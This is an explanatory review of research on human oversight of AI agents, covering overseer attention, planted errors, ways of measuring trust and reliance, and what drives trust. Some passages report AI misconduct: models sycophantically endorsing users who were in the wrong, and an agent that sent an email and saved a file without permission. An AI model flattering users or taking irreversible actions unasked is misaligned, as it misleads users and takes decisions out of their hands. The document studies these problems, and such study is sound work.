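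The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences cannot solve this if those preferences come from worn-out overseers. Bainbridge's argument is a further reason for caution, because until agents are good enough to work unsupervised, each improvement makes failures rarer and therefore harder for a person to catch.

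### What organisations can do

Breaks and rotation are the obvious remedies for failing attention. Before the crash, Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving. Afterwards, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. Two hours is an improvement, but it is still four times as long as the half-hour in Bainbridge's account.

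Supporters of rotation seldom mention that a fresh overseer, though more alert, knows less about what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge's manual operators came in early for this reason. Replacing the overseer of a long coding task every half hour might therefore improve attention but reduce situation awareness. Rotation probably suits work made up of short, unrelated decisions, such as reading one scan after another.

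Operators need practice to keep their skills, so Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if managers reject that idea. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to practice fast reactions. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated, so the training has to teach general ways of solving problems. Software developers could practice similarly by repairing a deliberately broken copy of their system without the agent. If the Polish doctors lost skill through disuse, regular unaided work might have prevented it, but the study did not test that.

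Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system to monitor the driver. The system chimes when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that these measures began to address the failures in oversight, but it did not base this on a test, and Uber was by then driving only a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Still, such a system would probably have chimed repeatedly during Vasquez's trip.

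A camera can record where people are looking but not whether they are thinking about what they see. Software that monitors how people review has the same limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, which could be a sign of waning attention. They also warn that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start changing their behavior to look good on the measure. For example, a developer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave each prompt open for ten seconds while reading email.

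Planted errors test attention more directly. At airport checkpoints, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the weapons. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people overseeing agents, who would take a break, change tasks or retrain after missing an error. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method once per person, to measure attention rather than to improve it.

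Of these remedies, planted errors come closest to having experimental support. In the later laboratory work by Wolfe and others, people searched images for rare targets, and several attempts to stop them from missing those targets failed. Short periods with common targets and full feedback did help, and the benefit lasted after targets became rare again. Mitchell and colleagues did not test planted errors, or any of their other proposals, on people who oversee agents.

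Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors can avoid this if the overseer learns immediately that the error was a test and not the agent's own mistake. They also make harmful prompts appear more often. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a company adds one planted harmful prompt to every 100, the developer sees harmful prompts about eleven times as often as before.

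The scores are less useful for judging individuals. A developer who catches 10 of the 20 planted errors they see in a month has an estimated catch rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. A company would learn more by pooling a whole team's results, for instance to see whether people miss more errors late in the day.

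## How is trust measured, and when is it warranted?

A planted error tests only whether an overseer catches one mistake. To learn what the overseer thinks of the agent, or whether they generally follow it too readily, researchers give people questionnaires, record how they respond to advice, or look for signs of trust in signals such as brain activity. None of these methods alone can show that trust is warranted, because that also depends on how well the agent performs.

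### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) presented in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* and published in a journal two years later. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". The scale is based on research into which words people associate with trust. According to a related paper, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, earlier questionnaires lacked this empirical basis and did not distinguish trust from distrust.

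The Trust in Automated Systems Survey has weaknesses. Its developers tested single words but did not report how they turned them into statements, according to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database (2025), a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two systems on the same scale is safer, since the skew probably affects both.

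Rehman asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched their system's performance, and those who trusted the system more were more likely to say that the two matched. This would happen even if many of them trusted it too much, because someone who overestimates a system will think their high opinion of it is correct.

### Watching what people do

The simplest measure of behaviour is how often a person's final answer agrees with the advice. But *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that agreement can overstate reliance, because the person might have given the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore have people answer, see the advice and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switched when their first answer differed from the advice.

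When the answers are numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a developer expects a job to take 10 days, an agent estimates 20, and the developer settles on 14. The weight of advice is the developer's shift divided by the gap between the two original estimates, which is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the developer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could result from everyone moving halfway or from half the group adopting the advice and half ignoring it. The weight also doesn't measure whether the shift was wise. If the job takes 12 days, the developer should have moved only half as far.

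Asking people for their own answer first has drawbacks too. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn that people may anchor on that answer, and that in many real settings people don't decide independently before seeing the advice. For example, a developer asked to approve file deletions hasn't first listed the files they would delete.

Questionnaires and behaviour agree only moderately as measures of trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust questionnaire followed an AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People with lower scores were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Counting how often people follow advice doesn't capture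 this difference, because someone who checks the evidence and then agrees is counted the same as someone who never checked.

### An aid that improved or got worse

Trust and reliance can also change separately over time. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten pictures, participants rated on a slider how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

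The analysis covered 80 people, after the researchers excluded those whose own answers were close to guesswork. They measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Reliance followed the aid's reliability. Reliance rose by an estimated 2 percentage points per block in one group and fell by 3 in the other. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (p < 0.001), although neither trend was on its own. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or across the blocks.

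If people had not noticed the aid changing, it is odd that they relied on it more when it was more reliable. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed even to judge their own performance. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that people switched to the aid's answer when they felt unsure. If the aid is always right, it disagrees with participants only when their first answer is wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. Someone who switches only when unsure will then switch more often as the aid improves, without forming a better opinion of it.

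In a similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups. Participants in that experiment did not answer before seeing the advice, and Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may change how people see the advice. The procedure for measuring reliance may therefore have affected the trust ratings.

### Brain signals

Questionnaires given during a task interrupt people, and those given afterwards capture only an overall impression, so some researchers look for signs of trust in heart rate, skin conductance or electrical activity in the brain. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students oversaw a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack with accuracy that varied between 90% and 30%. The students wore a cap with 62 electrodes and moved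 a slider whenever their trust changed. The researchers built a separate model for each person to predict the slider's position from the brain recordings. Measures of how activity in different brain regions synchronised usually predicted the position better than signal strength did.

These models learn from people's slider ratings, so they inherit any errors in those ratings. Bales and colleagues also tested each model on moments from the same one-hour session used to build it, so their results don't show whether it would work on another day. Predictions tended to be worst for people who reported large and frequent changes in trust, for whom continuous measurement would be most useful.

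### Comparing trust with performance

Some researchers use the term "warranted trust", which Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, treat as nearly the same as calibrated trust. It is easiest to test whether trust is warranted when a person's trust and the system's performance are measured in the same units. For example, researchers can ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, then count how many are. This is better than asking them to rate their trust on a slider, because a rating of 75 does not mean that someone expects the system to be right 75% of the time.

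A single comparison of this kind tests calibration, but not the resolution or specificity that Lee and See also described. Testing resolution requires several agents of different quality, because a user who expects every agent to be right 75% of the time would look perfectly calibrated if tested only on an agent with that accuracy.

Measuring functional specificity requires asking users separately about each thing the agent does. If an agent gets 95% of its tests and 55% of its database changes right, and does equal numbers of both, a user who expects 75% from each has the correct average but trusts the agent too little on tests and too much on database changes. Lee and See also wrote of temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in the agent over time. The ratings in Holland's experiment showed little of it, since they hardly changed when the aid's reliability doubled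 or halved.

Accuracy is also only part of what people trust. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a business that upgrades its equipment to a version that collects sensitive data. Workers may correctly believe that the machine does its job well but wrongly assume that it protects them from harm.

### Appropriate reliance, case by case

A user can know exactly how often an agent is right and still have no idea which of its answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure reliance with two ratios, both limited to cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

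- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Relative AI reliance is how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people with a right first answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right exactly half the time. Among the 100 people who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often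 as they switched to right advice, so they mostly stuck with their first answer and could barely tell good advice from bad. The researchers nonetheless took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well.

A single score for appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of cases in which people relied appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

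The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. That is a reasonable way to define reliance, but it excludes cases where both make the same mistake. These may be the most dangerous cases in practice, since there is no disagreement to make anyone check the answer.

### Why matching the rates is not enough

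Trust isn't necessarily warranted just because a user follows an agent 80% of the time and the agent is right 80% of the time. For example, suppose the user and the agent give opposite answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the agent is right on 80 of them. On each question, the user can follow the agent or keep their own answer.

| How the user decides | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Final answers right |
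|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows in all 100 cases | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows in 80 cases chosen at random (average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Follows in 80 cases, chosen with some skill | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

The random and the skilled user both follow the agent in 80% of cases, which matches its accuracy, but the skilled user gets 16 more answers right. The random user would do better by always following the agent. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how the final score depends on how often a user follows an agent. With these rates, the score can be anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on which cases the user overrides. They also show that a user who follows this agent in fewer than 60 of the 100 cases cannot beat it, however well the user chooses which cases to override.

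The two ratios do separate these users. The random user has a relative AI reliance of 80% and a relative self-reliance of 20%, while the skilled user has 90% and 60%. The ratios add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. In the hotel experiment, the sum was 101.5%.

### Two kinds of loss

A low score does not show whether the user followed the agent too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

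Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the agent exactly as often as the user did. The points lost to this restriction are the reliance loss, which comes from following the agent too often or too rarely. The remaining gap, down to the user's actual score, is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the agent in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the number of points the ideal decision-maker gains over always using the better of the person and the agent.

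Suppose a careful person in the example could spot all of the agent's mistakes. The ideal decision-maker would follow the agent in 80 cases and get all 100 right. The random and skilled users also follow it in 80 cases, so neither has any reliance loss. The random user has a discrimination loss of 32 points and the skilled user 16.

Suppose instead that the agent's mistakes look exactly like its right answers. The best policy is then to follow it in all 100 cases and get 80 right. Anyone who matches the agent's accuracy by following it in only 80 cases can expect to get 68 right, so the random user's loss is 12 points, all of it reliance loss. The user has behaved the same way in both situations, but needs to learn to spot the mistakes when they are visible and to stop overriding the agent when they aren't.

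Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main estimate of the ideal score was an upper bound, which could exaggerate this discrimination loss, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

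Another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing that people could improve on the AI.

### Agents that take many steps

These methods work best for separate decisions with known right answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and the same is true of many jobs that people give to agents. If a developer asks an agent to make a website faster, there may be many good ways to do it. A log would record an override if the developer rejected the agent's approach for an equally good one, even though neither had made a mistake. Experts could rate the finished website, but their rating would not show which of the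 developer's decisions had helped.

People also change their goals during a task. A user who asked for museum tickets for Saturday may see the price and decide to go on Sunday instead. Refusing to pay for the Saturday tickets would then not mean that the user distrusted the agent or had caught an error. To score the refusal correctly, researchers would need to know what the user wanted at that moment.

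Some errors appear long after the decision that caused them. For example, a developer might approve a format for storing addresses that works well until the first foreign customer places an order three months later. An experiment that ended after an hour would count the approval as correct. The decisions also depend on each other, since refusing the format would have changed what the agent did next. The steps of a task are therefore not a fixed set of cases like the 100 questions.

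Whether trust is well calibrated can depend on whether people are judging single steps or whole tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A user could therefore judge the steps accurately and still greatly overestimate the agent's chance of finishing the task.

Lee and See observed that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree. A developer might let an agent work alone for an hour, then read only its tests and rewrite one function by hand. Counting approvals would be a poor measure of how much this developer relied on the agent.

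## What makes people trust or distrust an agent?

People's trust in an agent depends partly on how well it performs, but also on things that reveal little about performance, such as whether it has a human voice or agrees with its user. People can trust an agent as much as it deserves only if they base their trust on the right evidence, so researchers have tried to separate these influences.

### Models of trust

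In their 1995 paper defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the person deciding whether to trust, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts.

Lee and See proposed three similar factors for trust in automation. Performance is how well a system does its job, process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. These roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order. A machine may have no goodwill of its own, but its designers can build it to serve its user or somebody else.

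An agent can do well on some of these qualities and badly on others. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) links the quality of an agent's output to ability, and staying within what it is authorised to do to integrity. An agent that writes an excellent email but sends it without permission gives its user reason to trust its ability but doubt its integrity.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is or how much is at risk. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about a system and experienced with it. For example, a developer might be wary of all automation, warier the night before a product launch, and warier still of an agent they have seen delete the wrong folder.

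The models are compatible because Mayer et al. and Lee and See describe what people believe about an agent, while Hoff and Bashir explain why those beliefs vary between people and over time.

### Reliability and predictability

According to Pochampally and colleagues, a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that features of a robot, such as its reliability, predicted people's trust in it better than features of the person or the environment. This ranking depends partly on what researchers chose to vary, since an experiment comparing a working robot with one that barely works will make reliability look very important.

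Daronnat and colleagues separated reliability from predictability in a video game. Thirty people defended cities from falling missiles by firing a gun that an agent aimed, and they could take over the aiming at any time. In simulations without a player, the reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the unreliable ones about 30%. At each level of reliability, one agent always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the left, and the other missed in random directions. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. After each 90-second round, players rated on a scale from 1 to 11 whether they could trust the agent.

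| Agent | Trust rating | Seconds per round the player spent aiming | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Reliable and predictable | 7.8 | 5.3 | 82% |
| Reliable but unpredictable | 6.3 | 10.6 | 72% |
| Unreliable but predictable | 2.2 | 24.2 | 60% |
| Unreliable and unpredictable | 2.2 | 27.7 | 58% |
| None | – | 25.1 | 64% |

Reliability had by far the larger effect. Predictability raised trust in the reliable agents but made no difference to trust in the unreliable ones. Even this increase in trust may have come from better results rather than from predictability itself. A player who knows that the agent always aims too high can correct for it, and players did destroy more missiles with the predictable agent.

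Players' age and gender were almost unrelated to their trust ratings, which fits the meta-analysis. But most of the players were postgraduates at one university, so the study could hardly have shown how a wide range of backgrounds affects trust.

Trust tracked reliability much more closely here than in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, where trust ratings hardly changed when an aid's accuracy doubled or halved. This is probably because players saw each missile explode or hit a city, while Holland's participants had little way to tell who was right. Coding agents make some errors that users notice immediately, such as a program that crashes, and others that may cause no trouble for months, such as a badly chosen format for addresses. Users will probably base their trust on the errors they can see, and so trust an agent too much if most of its errors stay hidden.

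### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Visible errors can also make people trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters but far from perfect. Participants who had seen it perform before choosing were less willing to use it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

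Many participants who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the human over the model, even though they knew the human had made larger errors. Someone who expected a model to be perfect could reasonably think less of it after seeing it err, but these participants seem to have held the model to a stricter standard than the human.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports a seemingly opposite result. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise the estimate after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

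Dietvorst found aversion to an algorithm after people had watched it make mistakes, which Logg's participants had not done. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one source for all their forecasts, whereas Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice.

The studies also differed in what they compared. Logg and colleagues mainly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, while Dietvorst and colleagues often compared an algorithm with the participant's own judgement. A person who gives algorithmic advice a weight of 0.4 and human advice a weight of 0.3 values algorithms more than other people's opinions, but still gives more weight to their own first estimate than to either. If they had to choose between the algorithm and themselves, they might well choose themselves. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative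 was the participant's own estimate. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

Together, the experiments suggest that trust in a new agent may start fairly high and then fall sharply after the first obvious mistake. A developer who has only heard about an agent is in a similar position to Logg's participants, but is closer to Dietvorst's after the agent breaks the build.

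*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) later described a simple way to reduce the aversion. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Their forecasts also improved, because the model was better than they were. But a designer could use the same method to win acceptance for a poor agent. For example, a user who can change the wording of an agent's plan may feel more comfortable with the plan even if the changes make it no safer.

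### Following a robot through smoke

People don't always stop relying on a machine after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in what seemed to be a fire. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a news release from the team's institution, Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes the experiment, which involved 42 volunteers, most of them college students.

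A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

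All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it go wrong. The team then tested worse failures on smaller groups. In one test, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Five people who saw this still followed it, according to Computerworld. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two people obeyed, and two more stayed beside the robot instead of leaving by a fire exit.

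The researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under time pressure. This would help explain why the result differed from earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, in which people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes.

The volunteers relied on the robot when they followed it, but perhaps not because they trusted it. They had already followed it once because the researchers asked them to, so they may have thought that following it was still their task. Some may also have guessed that the smoke was part of the study. A version in which a human stranger pointed to the back exit would have helped show how much of the effect was due to the robot.

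Even so, a failure a few minutes earlier had no visible effect on what people did. Dietvorst's participants could consider their choice calmly and easily rely on their own judgement instead. People in the smoky hallway had little time to think and may not have known the building. A developer using an agent to repair a crashed website at night has more in common with the volunteers in the hallway, although nobody has run that experiment.

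### Names, voices and fluent plans

Giving a machine human features can make people trust it more, even if it works no better. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator with a normal car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the car with human features most. The researchers found this in questionnaires, behaviour and physiological measurements, so it is less likely that participants were only being polite.

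Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, cite a study in which people trusted a system more when it spoke with a human voice than with a synthetic one. In another study they cite, passengers in a self-driving car preferred talking to a human-like assistant over using voice commands or a touch screen, and felt more in control of the journey. But the passengers also said they could not predict the assistant's intentions well enough to be sure they were in control. A human manner may therefore make an agent pleasant to work with without helping people predict what it will do. The missile players used that kind of knowledge to correct their agent.

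A language-model agent's well-written plan may have a similar effect. Pochampally and colleagues describe an experiment by He and others in which users easily misjudged agents doing everyday tasks when the agents' plans seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Good prose used to be weak evidence of competence, because a person who could write a clear plan had usually thought about it. A language model can write a clear plan for almost anything, so users should give its fluency much less weight.

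### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

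Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Some participants received replies that approved of what they had done, and others received replies that disapproved.

People trusted the approving model more. Across the experiments with an AI adviser, their belief in its capability was 6–8% higher and their belief in its integrity 6–9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants in the live chats came away 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the approving models as "objective" or "honest".

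In Mayer's model of trust, people took agreement as a sign of both ability and integrity, although an agent that approves of everything gives no evidence of either. An agent that agrees only when the user is right deserves more trust than one that always agrees, but the user cannot tell them apart from a single conversation.

The style of the reply mattered much less than its content. One of the experiments compared a warm, informal style with a neutral, machine-like one and found no general effect on trust, quality ratings or the wish to return. The two styles differed much less than the silent and talking cars in the driving simulator study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Both styles consisted of fluent personal advice, so even the neutral version may have seemed fairly human.

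In another experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. Disclosing that advice comes from a machine may therefore lower people's trust in it without reducing its influence.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because in practice people often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much approval raised trust and how much disapproval lowered it. All the participants lived in the United States, and they were getting personal advice, not delegating work. A coding agent that praises a bad design might gain trust in the same way, but the design will eventually cause failures that the user can see. Someone who gets a bad opinion about a quarrel may never have clear evidence that it was wrong.

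### Knowing about AI

Teaching people a little about AI may lead them to trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked people in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to follow it too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

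One plausible explanation is that people learn what AI can do before they learn how it fails. But the study did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may also have differed in education or interest in technology. The participants also had no aircraft or lives at stake.

General warnings may do little to help people find an agent's mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who did not program often missed critical flaws in an AI's data analysis, even after an explicit warning that AI makes mistakes. People who know that an agent can be wrong still need knowledge of the task to find where it went wrong. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course and still scored lower with flawed advice may have had the same difficulty.

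### How trust changes with use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but developers may use the same agent every day for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

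Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

If this is right, experienced users have moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop). But interruptions could rise even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt, while users with auto-approval can only interrupt. Suppose all users, whatever their experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approval. If the share of turns with auto-approval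 then rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. A gap that large between the modes is probably unrealistic, so the change of mode may not explain everything. Separate interruption rates for each mode would settle how much it explains, but Anthropic does not report them.

Other explanations are possible. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, so new users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start but taken a while to find the setting that allowed it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent are unlikely to have used it that much.

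Not every interruption catches a mistake. A language model classified about 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In some other cases, the user had enough to continue alone. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. If they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

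Judging whether people's trust has become better placed requires knowing how often the agent deserved it. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An increase in trust over this period would have been in the right direction. But a language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know far more about the agent than most users do.

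The usage data therefore show a change in working style, but not whether experienced users are better at judging the agent. Planting the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users would test that more directly. Experienced users may have lost little by turning off the prompts, since users approve 97% of them anyway. A repeat of the study would find different habits, because auto mode is now the default for most individual users.

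Software may also be a favourable case, because developers get regular feedback by running code to see if it works. A lawyer who delegates research to an agent could work with it for a year without learning which of its summaries had left out an important case.

### Students who delegated an email

A person may trust an agent with one job but not another. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students were familiar with chatbots, but none had used such an agent. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

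| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choose the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When asked what had been confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One wrote afterwards, "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, although they found the schedule useful.

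The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. At least one student felt this way even after telling the agent to send the email, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. The student evidently didn't feel that permission to do the task included permission to take its last, irreversible step.

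Students' trust depended on what the agent was doing, which Lee and See called functional specificity. The reason for the difference is less clear. High stakes alone do not explain it, because the email had the lowest trust rating even though submitting the wrong version of an assignment could cost a student marks. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. But in the assignment task the agent only identified the file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so a worse result may explain some of the drop in trust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and that their design cannot separate the causes.

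The students used a test email account and invented documents, so they were probably less anxious than they would have been with their own. They still wanted to approve important actions, with an average agreement of 4.60 out of 5. They might stop reading approval prompts after seeing dozens of them. But they mostly complained about a lack of consent, and a prompt can let people decide whether an email is sent even if it is a poor way to catch errors.

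### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a failure, an agent can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested apologies and promises in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), using a virtual building where a robot had already guided people badly. Both could restore trust if the robot offered them when it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it offered them immediately after the mistake. People may have forgotten the early apology by the time they had to decide, or may have cared about an apology only when they had a decision to make.

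Attempts to repair trust become less effective when an agent keeps making mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. None of these responses ever fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well over time, and denials did worst.

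The kind of failure also affects trust, at least between people. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when someone seemed to have lacked competence, but a denial worked better when they seemed to have lacked integrity. People readily believe that a careless person can improve, but they take an admission of dishonesty as a sign that it will happen again. By analogy, an apology might help an agent that wrote a faulty program more than one that sent an email without permission. Denial would still be a bad policy for the second agent, because its user could see in the log what it had done, and a false denial would give the user a much better reason to distrust it.

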